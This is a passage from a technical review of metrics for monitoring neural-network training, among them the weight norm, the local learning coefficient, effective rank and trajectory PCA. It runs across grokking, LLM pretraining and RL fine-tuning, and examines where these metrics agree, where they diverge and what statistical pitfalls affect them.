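Shuffling is a popular alternative to detrending, but it can make a correlation look more significant than it is, because it destroys the slow drift that produces nonsense correlations. Liu cut the grokking run into blocks of neighboring checkpoints, then repeatedly shuffled the blocks and recomputed the correlation. The shuffled correlations had a standard deviation of only 0.125, which made the observed 0.80 for the raw score (after training accuracy had saturated) look extremely strong. However, the typical correlation between independent random walks is 0.49, and compared with that, 0.80 is high but not astonishing.

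### Treating runs as the unit

Successive checkpoints depend on each other, so for most claims the sample size that matters is the number of runs. In the study by Li and colleagues, even the weakest row of the table has 79 positive runs out of 90. If the signs were coin tosses, the expected number would be 45, with a standard deviation of 4.7, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The runs are not fully independent, because each combination of model and task has five of them. Counting runs also cannot replace detrending, because a shared drift would give all 90 the same sign.

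Comparing runs can also show that a metric works only within a run. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracked the weight norm in 20 configurations of a grokking network, 14 of which had a real delay between memorizing and generalizing. In all 14, the norm was lower at generalization than at memorization. But the norm at memorization barely correlated with when a network grokked (rank correlation 0.06). Networks whose norm fell faster tended to grok earlier. So an alarm set at the same norm for every run might fail where one based on the norm's rate of change works.

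When runs differ in more than their random seed, the other differences can produce a correlation by themselves. Jithendrakumar (2026), in *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets*, fine-tuned image classifiers and counted sudden jumps during training in how well a layer's internal signals separated the image classes. On CIFAR-100, the number of jumps had a correlation of −0.87 with final accuracy across 15 runs, so networks with fewer jumps tended to be more accurate.

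The 15 runs came from three architectures, with 18, 50 and 101 layers.

| Architecture (five runs each) | Average number of jumps | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.8 | 56.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 7.8 | 49.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 7.8 | 46.2% |

The three pairs of averages alone have a correlation of −0.96, so Jithendrakumar controlled for architecture in two ways. Treating depth as a number left a correlation of −0.69, which was still statistically significant. But the count jumps between 18 and 50 layers and then stays flat, which a straight line in depth cannot describe, so part of the architecture effect remains in the residuals. Treating architecture as a category removes that effect completely, because it subtracts each architecture's average from both numbers before correlating them. The resulting correlation was −0.26.

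With 15 runs, the 95% range for that last figure is about −0.71 to 0.34 by the usual approximate formula, so a moderate real effect is still possible. On CIFAR-10, with 30 runs, the correlation went from −0.84 to 0.04. The number of layers, which is known before training starts, predicted accuracy better than the jump count on CIFAR-10 (−0.93) and about equally well on CIFAR-100 (−0.86).

### More seeds, and runs in which nothing happens

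A plot of one well-behaved run doesn't show how often other runs behave differently. A single-author forum post from 2026 gives an example from a toy model of superposition, a tiny network that represents more features than it has dimensions. In the standard account, the effective rank of the network's weights stays at about 1.8 for a while and then jumps to 2, and the LLC should reflect the change.

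The author trained 20 seeds with identical settings, and only about a quarter of them showed the plateau and jump. If five of 20 did, the true share could plausibly be between 11% and 47%. In runs with a clean jump, the LLC was higher at the jump than at random points of the same run, so a researcher who happened to start with one of those seeds could have published a convincing plot from that run alone.

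The more damaging test used a quiet regime, in which the data is less sparse and the network keeps two features, so there is no transition to detect. The LLC still drifted about three times as much there as in the standard setting, so an alarm based on LLC drift would have responded most strongly to the runs with no transition. The author also found that features appeared around step 700, while the LLC responded to the jump in rank, which came much later. This is one person's informal report on a very small network, too little to support a general conclusion. But the test is easy to repeat, and it reveals a fault that plots of successful runs would not show.

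Runs without the event are especially important to include when the event is rare. Suppose 5 runs in 100 contain the event, and a monitor catches all five but also goes off in a tenth of the other 95. It then raises nine or ten false alarms along with the five real ones, so about two thirds of its alarms are false. The monitor could still correlate almost perfectly with the event in runs chosen because they contain it.

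### Changing the training so that the metrics separate

If a training recipe always moves two metrics together, a researcher can't tell them apart by analyzing its logs. They have to run an experiment for which the competing explanations predict different outcomes, for example by changing the weight decay, the starting norm or the data. Researchers have tested the weight norm in grokking this way more than any other metric.

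In the account that *Omnigrok* proposed, weight decay shrinks the norm roughly exponentially, $\lVert w(t)\rVert \approx e^{-\gamma t}\lVert w_0\rVert$, until it reaches a level $w_c$ at which the network generalizes. Solving for the time gives

$$t = \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{\lVert w_0\rVert}{w_c}$$

With the learning rate fixed, $\gamma$ is proportional to the weight decay, so doubling the weight decay should halve the wait. A smaller starting norm should also shorten it.

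Results from ordinary runs seem to support setting an alarm at a fixed norm. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) recorded the norm at which five networks of equal width generalized. The standard deviation was about 15% of the mean, even though changing the activation function greatly changed how long the networks took to generalize. Truong and colleagues found even closer agreement at strong weight decay. A tenfold change in learning rate changed the grokking time by a factor of seven, but the norm at grokking stayed between 48.7 and 49.1.

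Their clamp experiment shows why that would be a mistake. When they held the norm constant, the network generalized at whatever value they had chosen. The time it took grew exponentially with the norm,

$$T_{\text{grok}} \propto e^{\alpha\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the held norm divided by the norm at which an unclamped network groks, and $\alpha$ is about 7.5. A norm 10% higher roughly doubles the wait. In a small attention model without normalization, $\alpha$ was about 15, so the same 10% multiplies the wait by 4.5. The apparent threshold is simply where the norm has got to by the time an unclamped network generalizes. The exponential fit is close only for norms within about 15% of that value, and at much higher norms the delay grows more slowly.

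The design of the intervention also mattered. Rescaling the weights only once changed the grokking time by at most about 15%, so a researcher who stopped there would have concluded that the norm has little influence on timing.

With other changes to training, networks can generalize while their norm rises. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) collects two earlier examples of grokking with a rising norm, one on modular addition without weight decay and one on handwritten digits with a modified loss. *When Data Falls Short* first trained a teacher network until it grokked addition modulo 113, then trained a student on addition modulo 107 to match the teacher's output probabilities. With only 20% of the possible questions, a network trained in the normal way had not generalized after 30,000 iterations. The student generalized quickly, without weight decay and with a rising norm. Distillation gives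 the student information that ordinary labels lack, so this experiment is weak evidence about ordinary grokking, but it does show that a falling norm is not necessary for generalization.

I think both sides of the dispute are partly right, and that the norm controls when grokking happens in networks where it also sets the scale of the outputs. The effect is weaker in networks with normalization layers, and Truong and colleagues concede that the norm does not control the timing when the regularization rewards something other than small weights, such as sparsity.

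Interventions can also show that the same change in a metric can accompany opposite changes in training. When Karlov and Kravatskiy froze most of an image classifier during training, the dimension estimate from the weight-norm log fell, and the weights moved in fewer directions. When they deleted half the weights of a small classifier, the estimate fell again, but the updates spread over more directions. A researcher therefore cannot infer from a drop in the estimate that the weights are moving in fewer directions.

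Li and colleagues directly changed what their metric measures by making the sizes of different examples' gradients more alike in every batch, starting from checkpoints saved at different stages of training. Doing this from the start of training hardly changed the gap between training and validation accuracy, but starting after training accuracy had reached 87.5% shrank the median gap by 11.8 percentage points. The timing fits their theory that networks learn shared patterns first and the peculiarities of single examples later. However, in repeated runs that started at 75% training accuracy, the gap shrank because training accuracy fell more (5.4 points) than validation accuracy did (1.0 point). The version of the metric that ignores the overall size of the gradients mostly fell along with the gap, while the version that includes size rose in 56 of 60 conditions, typically by a factor of more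 than 20.

### A task on which the LLC and the weight norm part ways

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains the best documented case of the LLC and the weight norm moving in opposite directions. It is the journal version of the study that applied the LLC estimator throughout training. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues trained a transformer with about 50,000 weights on in-context linear regression, in which the model must predict the next value from noisy examples of a linear function chosen at random for each input sequence. Plateaus in the LLC divide the run into five stages.

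| Stage ends at step | Change in test loss | Change in LLC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 |
| 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 |
| 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 |
| 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 |
| 500,000 | −0.03 | +3.6 |

In the later stages where the LLC falls, the weight norm rises, probably because a large fraction of the weights in the normalization layers shrink to zero. Suppose a network multiplies a signal by $g$ and then by $u$. Once $g$ is exactly zero, $u$ can take any value without changing the output. The norm still includes the size of $u$, while the LLC depends only on directions that affect the loss. Each ordinary direction that stops affecting the loss lowers the LLC by $1/2$, so a fall of 44 would correspond to losing about 88 such directions. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that the shrinking weights explain part of the fall, but they did not test this by preventing the weights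 from shrinking to zero.

Measures of curvature also moved differently from the LLC. The curvature began to fall around step 20,000, while the LLC was still rising, and began to rise around step 120,000, while the LLC was still falling. Only one of the four boundaries between stages was visible in the curvature. The same five stages appeared in all five seeds tested.

During the two stages in which the LLC fell, the model's predictions kept improving slowly on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. This matters for monitoring because test loss on typical inputs did not reveal the decline, while the LLC changed direction at about the same time. It is unknown whether the LLC would reliably indicate such a loss of robustness elsewhere, since the two changes merely coincided in one setting, and Hoogland and colleagues leave the causal question open.

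### What happened when many measures faced the same tests

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar, earlier test on finished networks. The researchers trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks, systematically varying common settings such as depth, width, learning rate and weight decay. They computed over 40 measures that theory or experiment had linked to the gap between training and test performance. For each measure, they checked whether it correctly ranked networks that differed in only one setting, then averaged the results over settings. This stops a measure from scoring well merely because it responds to depth, for example, and depth happens to affect the gap.

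Many measures based on weight norms predicted generalization poorly. For some, larger values went with better generalization, the opposite of what theory predicts. Measures of sharpness, which record how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly, did best overall.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues objected that averages can hide failures (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020). A measure that is right about nine settings and always wrong about the tenth scores 90%, but it will mislead someone whose next network differs in the tenth. They therefore judged each measure by its worst case across controlled changes. By that standard, no measure did better than a coin toss at predicting whether the gap would grow or shrink. I think a safety monitor should also be judged by its worst case, because the new training run will differ from the old ones, possibly in the way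 the monitor handles worst.

### Prediction and explanation

Defenders of principled metrics can reasonably argue that a metric requiring little compute may predict an event equally well without explaining what happened inside the network. Roughness predicted every loss spike in the transformer, but it does not describe the motion behind them.

In simpler systems, the dimension estimate can distinguish cases that the participation ratio scores about the same. Karlov and Kravatskiy built signals from four tones. When the tones were harmonics of one frequency, a single phase determined the state of the whole signal, and the estimate was close to 1. When the four frequencies were unrelated, it was close to 4. They then trained recurrent networks to produce both kinds of signal. The participation ratio, computed with PCA on the activity of all the neurons, was similar in the two cases because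 it counts straight directions, and both cases used about the same number. The dimension estimate, computed from the activity of one neuron, ranked the two cases correctly in every matched comparison.

The LLC has similar advantages. Cullen and colleagues derived exact formulas for it in a class of small networks that learn modular arithmetic, so experiments can test the predicted values. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) computes it for single attention heads of a small language model, which helps locate a change within the network. (A fair comparison here would use the norm of each head's weights, not the norm of the whole model.) The LLC can also point to a change that nobody knew to look for. In the regression transformer, counting the normalization weights near zero would track the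 collapse with almost no compute, but a researcher needs some reason to start counting them.

Despite these advantages, the LLC takes a lot of computation to estimate. For a language model of only 3 million weights, Hoogland and colleagues needed about 200 hours on a graphics processor to compute it at every checkpoint, using 20 random walks of 200 steps at each one. Later runs with fewer walks took much less time. The computation is easier to justify for a one-off investigation than for an alarm that must run continuously.

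Having a theory of what a metric measures does not guarantee that the metric will transfer better to new settings. In one experiment, Karlov and Kravatskiy fitted alarms for sudden changes in training on a single network that classified handwritten digits, then applied them unchanged to ten other settings. The alarm based on the dimension estimate, which has a theory behind it, caught 26 of 87 changes. An alarm based on the spread of the log around its trend caught 85, with about the same number of false alarms.

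## Whether the pattern persists in pretraining larger language models

A network trained on modular addition has one thing to learn, whereas a language model has to learn spelling, grammar, facts and much else. If different skills change the weights in different directions, pretraining a large model should use more directions than a toy run, and its metrics should be able to disagree more. The published evidence doesn't settle whether this happens. The studies that count directions in weight space only cover models with up to about 2 billion weights, and their low counts are weaker evidence than they seem. Studies of models with up to 12 billion weights find metrics that clearly diverge, but mostly when the metrics are measured on the models' internal signals or on a single matrix.

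### Two or three directions at a time

The lowest counts come from short stretches of training. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories*, studied a story-trained transformer like the one in the AdamW experiments, with 51 million weights, and the smallest version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, with 124 million. Xu saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and subtracted each one from the next, so each row of the data is an update instead of a position. The analysis takes ten consecutive updates, which cover 2,000 steps, and finds the eigenvalues of their dot products. The square roots of these are the singular values, $\sigma_1 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_{10}$. Xu defines the "signal rank" as the $k$ with the largest ratio

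$$\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_{k+1}}$$

and then moves the window forward by one update.

In the smaller model, the signal rank was 2 in all four seeds, with a peak ratio of about 1.75. Xu concludes that two directions carry the training signal and that noise dominates the others. But a large ratio doesn't mean the remaining values are small. If two singular values are 1.75 and the other eight are 1, the two leading directions hold only 43% of the squared movement. The companion paper *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) reports that all ten values exceeded the theoretical noise threshold by a factor of at least 8 in every window of both models. The signal rank therefore marks the biggest drop in the singular values, and several of the directions after it may also carry signal.

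For GPT-2, Xu instead arrived at three directions by choosing the ratio that followed validation loss most closely. This was the ratio after the third value, with an absolute correlation of 0.87, but the largest ratio came after the first or second value, depending on the phase of training. The ratio after the fourth value had an absolute correlation of 0.86, so this criterion barely distinguishes three directions from four. The chosen ratio also averaged only about 1.08, which is hardly a gap.

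Xu compares the results with isotropic noise, a random walk whose steps are equally likely to point in any direction and all have about the same length. Real updates vary in length, which can raise the signal rank by itself. Random updates in such a large space are almost perpendicular, so their singular values are almost equal to their lengths. A window with two updates 1.75 times as long as the rest would therefore have a signal rank of 2 even if the updates' directions were unrelated. A random walk with the real step lengths, like the one Tarasov and colleagues used, would show how much of the gap comes from this variation in length.

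Even if every window reliably showed two directions, the whole run could use many more. If each window of 2,000 steps used two new directions, a run of 10,000 steps would use ten, and a run of 143,000 steps would use more than 140. The AdamW experiments suggest that the directions do change, since the dominant directions early and late in the run were only partly aligned.

The ratio did respond when Xu switched GPT-2's training data to a different text collection at step 17,800, and Xu could use it to locate the switch to within 200 to 400 steps. But the learning-rate schedule changed at the same point, and validation loss fell from 3.29 to 3.16 between the checkpoints on either side. Xu concedes that at this scale the ratio offers no practical advantage over measuring validation loss directly.

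The relationship with loss was also unstable. Over seven successive windows, the correlation was about −0.95 late in pretraining, between 0.70 and 0.90 after the switch, and negative again once the model began to overfit. Neighboring windows share nine of their ten updates, so the ratio changes smoothly, and short samples of smooth series often have correlations this strong by chance. Which metric moved first also depended on the window length. With ten updates per window, the loss moved one checkpoint earlier than the ratio. With 30, the closest match was with a different ratio, which moved two checkpoints earlier than the loss. Choosing the window length after seeing the results could therefore easily produce an apparent early warning.

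### Averaged checkpoints and angles between weights

The strongest claim for models of up to 2 billion weights is that late pretraining follows a single line. *Extra-Merge* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took checkpoints 500 steps apart, averaged each one with the seven before it, and ran centred PCA on five consecutive averages. The first component held more than 94% of the variance in GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 124 million to 2 billion weights. Without the averaging, the variance was spread over several components.

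Averaging alone can produce such a number. In a random walk, the step from one average to the next is the mean of eight consecutive raw steps, and neighboring means share seven of them. The dot product of an averaged step with itself is therefore proportional to 8, and its dot products with the next three steps are proportional to 7, 6 and 5. PCA on five points of such a path puts about 96% of the variance in the first component.

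| Type of random path | First component, five raw points | First component, five averaged points |
|---|---|---|
| Free random walk | 65% | 96% |
| Independent scatter around a fixed point | 25% | 65% |

The calculation shows that averaging makes a random walk more linear, contrary to Zhou and colleagues' argument that it would only shrink the walk. Their result for a longer stretch has the same problem. With 16 averaged checkpoints of the smallest GPT-2, the first component still held more than 80%, and a free random walk gives about 84%. Their figures would be good evidence of a consistent direction if the raw checkpoints merely scattered around a slowly moving point, but they are no evidence of one if the weights wander freely over 500 steps.

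The loss provides better evidence. On the straight line between two neighboring raw checkpoints, the loss was lowest near the middle, as if the weights were bouncing across a valley, while between neighboring averaged checkpoints it fell steadily. When Zhou and colleagues moved the weights further along the first component, validation loss usually fell again without any training. Moving in a random direction in a billion-dimensional space would be very unlikely to lower the loss, so the averaged path points downhill. However, this doesn't show that the other directions are unimportant.

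They also applied the method to Pythia-12B, the largest in a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI, which released 154 checkpoints of each model. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 56.9% to 57.5%. They used this average to decide how far to move, so the small gain is weak evidence about the larger model's geometry.

An older study, *Hallmarks of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks* (Singh, He and colleagues, 2024), covers the whole Pythia family. It treated the weights at each of 39 checkpoints as a single vector and measured the cosine of the angle between every pair. The average cosine rose from 0.65 for the model with 14 million weights to about 0.82 for those with 6.9 and 12 billion. Larger models therefore changed direction less, measured from the point where all weights are zero.

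Singh and colleagues attribute this seemingly simpler path mostly to the network's width. In a layer of width $n$, a typical starting weight has size about $1/\sqrt n$. To change the layer's output by a moderate amount, training needs to change each weight by only about $1/n$, because many small changes add up. The total change is therefore smaller than the starting weights by a factor of about $\sqrt n$, so in a very wide network the weight vector hardly changes direction.

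The cosine between checkpoints can be high even if the weights have moved in many different directions. Suppose the starting weights have length 1 and ten checkpoints are each displaced from them by 0.5, in directions perpendicular to the starting weights and to each other. The cosine between any two checkpoints is then $1/(1+0.25) = 0.8$, although their displacements span ten dimensions. The team compared training trajectories with random walks only for an image classifier, and found that training moved in more consistent directions.

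### Internal signals that change direction while the loss falls

Measurements of the models' internal signals look less simple. At the NeurIPS 2025 conference, Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, presented a study of Pythia models up to 12 billion weights and of OLMo-2, another open model family, at 1 and 7 billion. They fed 15,000 passages of text to each checkpoint. For each passage they recorded the last layer's hidden state at the final token, which is the list of numbers from which the model predicts what comes next. They then found the shares of variance $p_i$ along the principal directions of these 15,000 points and computed an effective rank:

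$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

RankMe gives more weight to small directions than the participation ratio does. For shares of 90%, 5% and 5%, RankMe is 1.48 and the participation ratio is 1.23. The researchers also measured how steeply the shares decline from the largest to the smallest.

Both measures changed direction during training, while the loss mostly fell. The effective rank dropped sharply as the learning rate warmed up, then grew two- to threefold, and later declined. The same three phases appeared in both families, at different sizes and in intermediate layers. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) describes a similar sequence in Pythia-1.4B, where another measure of the hidden states fell, recovered and fell again late in training. The number of phases may not be fixed, since the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 model seemed to go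 through further expansion and compression late in its run.

The phases coincided with changes in what the models could do. Li and colleagues compared the Pythia models' predictions with those of a program that looks up which word most often followed the same phrase in a collection of text. The predictions agreed most closely towards the end of the expansion phase. Accuracy on multiple-choice science questions rose through both later phases, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, rose mostly during the last one.

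A monitor based on effective rank would therefore not duplicate one based on loss. It would also need different rules for different phases of training, because an alarm for falling rank would go off twice in a healthy run.

The weights may follow a simple path even when RankMe reverses direction during training. RankMe measures how many directions hidden states vary in across passages at one checkpoint, whereas trajectory PCA measures how many directions the weights move in between checkpoints. For example, a model could have two hidden values, $x_1$ and $zx_2$, where the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent with variance 1 and $z$ is the only weight that changes. As $z$ moves evenly from 1 to −1, the effective rank falls from 2 to 1 and rises back to 2, even though the weights move in a straight line. Such reversals show that a metric doesn't simply follow the loss, but they don't show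 how many directions the weights move in.

Li and colleagues reproduced all three phases in a small linear model only when some classes were much more common than others and the model had fewer features than classes. Language models meet both conditions, because word frequencies in ordinary text vary enormously and a model's hidden state has far fewer dimensions than its vocabulary has tokens. Modular addition, the usual toy task, doesn't meet the first condition because every answer is equally common. A metric based on effective rank could therefore show no reversal in a grokking experiment but still change direction in a language model.

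### Two dates for one skill

The last step of a language model turns the hidden state $h$ into predictions by scoring every token in the vocabulary. The score for a token $v$ is the dot product $h\cdot w_v$, where $w_v$ is that token's row in the output matrix. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied how this matrix develops in Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion weights and in the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2.

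One set of 256 directions, shared by the token rows from all of a model's checkpoints, explained 41% of the variance in those rows at 160 million weights and 23% at 1 billion. The larger model's rows are still more concentrated relative to an even spread. A row has 768 numbers in the smaller model and 2,048 in the larger one, so 256 directions would explain 33% and 12.5% if the rows were spread evenly in every direction. The drop from 41% to 23% is therefore not evidence of richer structure in the larger model. A third of that model's 32 checkpoints also come from the first 512 of 143,000 steps, so the 23% partly describes rows that are still close to their random starting values.

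The spread of token rows is only indirect evidence about the dimension of a trajectory. Each point in this analysis is one token at one checkpoint, so most of the variation is between tokens. Trajectory PCA would instead treat the whole matrix at each checkpoint as a single point. If every row grew by the same factor, the matrix would move along a straight line, even if its rows spanned 2,048 dimensions at every checkpoint.

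He and colleagues found an early period in which many features of the matrix change together. They combined six measures of change, such as how far directions rotate and how much their strengths vary, into a score that is high only when several measures rise at once. To see how often this would happen by chance, they shifted each measure in time by a different amount, which preserves its shape but destroys its alignment with the others. In all three Pythia models, the score peaked between steps 512 and 1,600, and the peak was higher than chance would usually produce. In OLMo-2, the peak was not clearly higher than chance ($p = 0.12$). This is useful evidence that metrics can also change together in models with billions of weights, although all six measures describe the same matrix, and the Pythia window includes the end of learning-rate warmup.

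The metrics diverge most clearly at about the same time. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should prefer "are" to "is". He et al. trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's hidden state, to tell whether the subject was singular or plural. At step 512 of Pythia-6.9B, the probe was already almost always right, but the model's choice between the two verbs was still no better than chance. Replacing the model's output matrix with one from any other intermediate checkpoint did not help.

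Two measures of the same skill can therefore show it appearing at different points in training. A monitor based on the model's answers would detect the skill later than one that probes its hidden states. The probe isn't necessarily better, because it learns from labeled examples and can find information that the model doesn't yet use. On several tasks, the gap also closed later in training, so it mainly affects monitoring early in a run.

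Two metrics can change at different times even if the model is moving in only one direction. If probe accuracy reaches its maximum when a coordinate $z$ passes 0.2, and output accuracy starts to rise at 0.3, one coordinate accounts for both curves. An experiment with small models gives a better reason to treat the two metrics as separate. He and colleagues pretrained models with 31 million weights that differed only in the learning rate of the output matrix. The early gap between a probe and the model's own predictions was larger when the matrix learned more slowly. With the slowest setting, the gap closed by step 2,048, compared with step 1,024 for the others. The final losses differed by no more than 0.06, so a developer who compared only the finished models would hardly notice that the setting had changed the timing.

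### The gap above 7 billion weights

The large studies and the studies that count directions barely overlap.

| Study | Weights in the models | What the study measured | Comparison with random movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu | 51M and 124M | Updates in short windows | Isotropic noise |
| Zhou and colleagues | 124M to 2B | Averages of checkpoints | A verbal argument |
| Singh and colleagues | 14M to 12B | Angles between weights | Only for an image classifier |
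| Li and colleagues | Up to 12B | Hidden states | None with the pretraining curves |
| He and colleagues | 160M to 7B | Rows of the output matrix | Measures shifted in time |

A brief literature search found no 2026 study that gives the effective dimension of a weight trajectory for a model above 7 billion weights. Random projection, which replaces each update with a much shorter list of numbers, could keep storage from being the main obstacle. Xu found that it preserved the singular-value ratios to within 6 to 7% on average when the list was ten times as long as the window. By the same rule, the 154 checkpoints of Pythia-12B would need only about 1,500 numbers each. Computing them would still require reading several terabytes of weights once, but the PCA and a matched random-walk baseline would then take almost no computation. The rule comes from two models with at most 124 million weights,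 so it would need to be checked at the larger size.

### Many small transitions can add up to a smooth curve

One argument for expecting richer structure in large runs is that they contain many sudden changes which the average loss conceals. The quantization model of neural scaling, by Michaud, Liu and colleagues, gives this idea a mathematical form. It treats a model's abilities as a list of separate skills that the model either has or lacks. Common skills come first because they reduce the loss most. Suppose that the share of predictions requiring skill $k$ is proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that each missing skill costs the same on every prediction that needs it. After the first $n$ skills, the loss that remains is

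$$L_n - L_\infty \;\propto\; \sum_{k>n} k^{-(1+\alpha)} \;\approx\; \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss of a model that has every skill. This is a smooth curve, even though each skill arrives suddenly. One further skill removes a fraction of about $\alpha/n$ of the remaining loss. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and 1,000 skills already learned, that is 0.05%, far too little to see in a plot. If the skill is a dangerous one, the loss curve gives no warning of it.

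Many predictions need more than one skill, which makes the transitions hard to find even in the loss on a single token. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2026), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, address this by splitting each token's loss into contributions from different directions in weight space. If the weights move by $\Delta\theta$ between two checkpoints, the contribution of direction $b$ to the change in loss on example $x$ is approximately

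$$\big(b\cdot\nabla L(x)\big)\,\big(b\cdot\Delta\theta\big)$$

plus a correction for curvature. The first factor measures how strongly the example's loss depends on that direction, and the second measures how far the weights moved along it. The directions come from the steepest eigenvectors of the Hessian at successive checkpoints. Since steep directions often reflect only bouncing, the researchers discard those along which the average loss rises over training. They then group tokens whose contributions change at similar times.

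They tested the method on the addition of three-digit numbers, using a transformer with 9 million weights. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the cases that require carrying a 1. In the best group, only 51% of the tokens involved a carry. When they split the loss by direction, that figure rose to 97%. About 36% of the groups based on the split loss changed most sharply after the overall loss had flattened, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. In a model with 40 million weights trained on Wikipedia, 22 of 26 directions had at least one group with a simple grammatical description, such as a comma after a parenthetical phrase.

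Kangaslahti and colleagues see this as support for Nanda and colleagues' speculation that "phase transitions are everywhere". However, their data selection makes falling curves easier to find, because for each direction they removed every token whose contribution to the loss rose, about half of the tokens. Both models also had only three layers, so the experiments show that an average can hide transitions but don't show how many occur in a frontier run.

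If large runs do contain thousands of transitions, PCA could still make them look simple. Suppose a run learns 1,000 skills one after another, and each skill moves the weights the same distance in a new direction, perpendicular to the earlier ones. The dot product of two positions, measured from the start of the run, is then proportional to the number of skills they have in common. A long random walk has the same pattern of dot products, so the first component holds 61% of the variance and the participation ratio is 2.5, despite the 1,000 separate skills.

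Ordinary metrics would also agree closely on this run. Suppose two metrics each rise by an independent random amount between 0 and 1 whenever the model learns a skill. Their correlation over the whole run is about 0.999. A metric that ignored one skill would look almost the same as one that included it.

The case for a simple main path rests mostly on the training data, because the strong patterns in a text collection are the same for a small model and a large one. A few of these patterns could account for most of the movement, as in the linear models of Mao and colleagues. The tendency of loss to fall smoothly at every size is poor evidence for a simple path, because the quantization model predicts it too. The argument from data is stronger, but it concerns the directions that hold most of the variance and gives no reason to expect a rarely needed skill to lie along them.

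A training experiment that changes how often one skill occurs in the data could distinguish the two accounts better than measuring another variance share. If one main coordinate controls when every skill appears, the order of the skills should stay the same. If the skill has a direction of its own, it should appear earlier or later while the timing of the others stays roughly the same. The learning-rate experiment on a model with 31 million weights comes close to such a test, because a change to one matrix altered the delay between two metrics and left the final loss almost unchanged.

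## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A model learns nearly everything it knows during pretraining. The later stages start from a capable model and train it for something narrower, such as better answers to math problems. If the weights already contain most of what the new behavior needs, a few adjustments may be enough, even in a very large model. The later stages could therefore be simpler to monitor than pretraining, but that depends on what exactly is low-dimensional.

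### Small changes to a capable model

*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied the random-subspace method to fine-tuning. The researchers reached 90% of normal fine-tuned performance on a test of recognizing paraphrases by adjusting only 200 numbers, which a random projection spread over all the weights of the language model RoBERTa. Pretraining lowered the count of numbers required, and larger models tended to need fewer after the same number of pretraining updates.

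Low-rank adapters, usually called LoRA, use the same idea in practice. They freeze a weight matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns and learn a change of the form

$$\Delta W = BA$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and $r = 16$, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In reinforcement learning, even small values of $r$ can match full fine-tuning, according to work by the company Thinking Machines that Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) cite in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*. Like random subspaces, adapters show how little freedom training needs, but a run that can change every weight may still use more.

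### Compressing the update

The recent studies of reinforcement learning mostly use verifiable rewards, which means that a program checks each answer, for example to a math problem. Many of them examine the rank of the update. Any change to a weight matrix is a sum of simple pieces,

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$$

and its rank is the number of pieces with $\sigma_i$ above zero. If the first piece alone reproduces the model's new ability, the update is easy to compress.

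The rank of the weight updates doesn't determine the dimension of the training path. If $\Delta W_t = tI$ at step $t$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, every update has full rank, but the path is a straight line. If $\Delta W_t = u_tv^{\top}$ and $u_t$ points in a new direction at each checkpoint, every update has rank 1, but the path keeps adding dimensions.

The strongest compression result comes from Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*. They studied models with 7 to 32 billion weights, kept only the largest piece of each matrix's update, and rescaled it to the size of the whole update. The compressed models averaged 99% of the fully trained models' accuracy on reasoning tests. Models trained by supervised fine-tuning or distillation needed more pieces.

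That percentage is a ratio of accuracies, so it is lenient. If training raises accuracy from 60% to 80% and the compressed model scores 79.2%, the ratio is 99%, but the compressed model has kept 96% of the gain. Ye and colleagues found that the first piece holds little of the update's squared size and would have almost no effect without rescaling. If it held 4%, rescaling would multiply it by five. The compressed model is therefore a different model that solves the math problems about as well but may behave differently elsewhere.

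Ye and colleagues found such differences on a safety benchmark. Compression lowered the score in four of five models, for example from 77.4 to 73.2 in one and from 86.6 to 82.2 in another. The fifth model improved from 45.2 to 66.1, but its training had also included supervised fine-tuning. They conclude that the discarded pieces preserve safety and general knowledge. The rescaling could also explain the drops, because enlarging one piece several times over could do damage by itself. Either way, math scores alone would not have shown the change in safety.

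*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the low-rank account. In the released models studied, reinforcement learning left 68.5 to 96% of the weights effectively unchanged, but the updates had over 99% of the maximum possible rank. Rank counts every component, however small, so a matrix can have full rank even if one component accounts for most of its magnitude.

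Rounding may also contribute to both findings. The models store weights in a format where neighboring values around 0.02 are about 0.0001 apart. Rounding usually erases changes much smaller than this, and the changes that survive are scattered irregularly, so together they tend to form a high-rank update.

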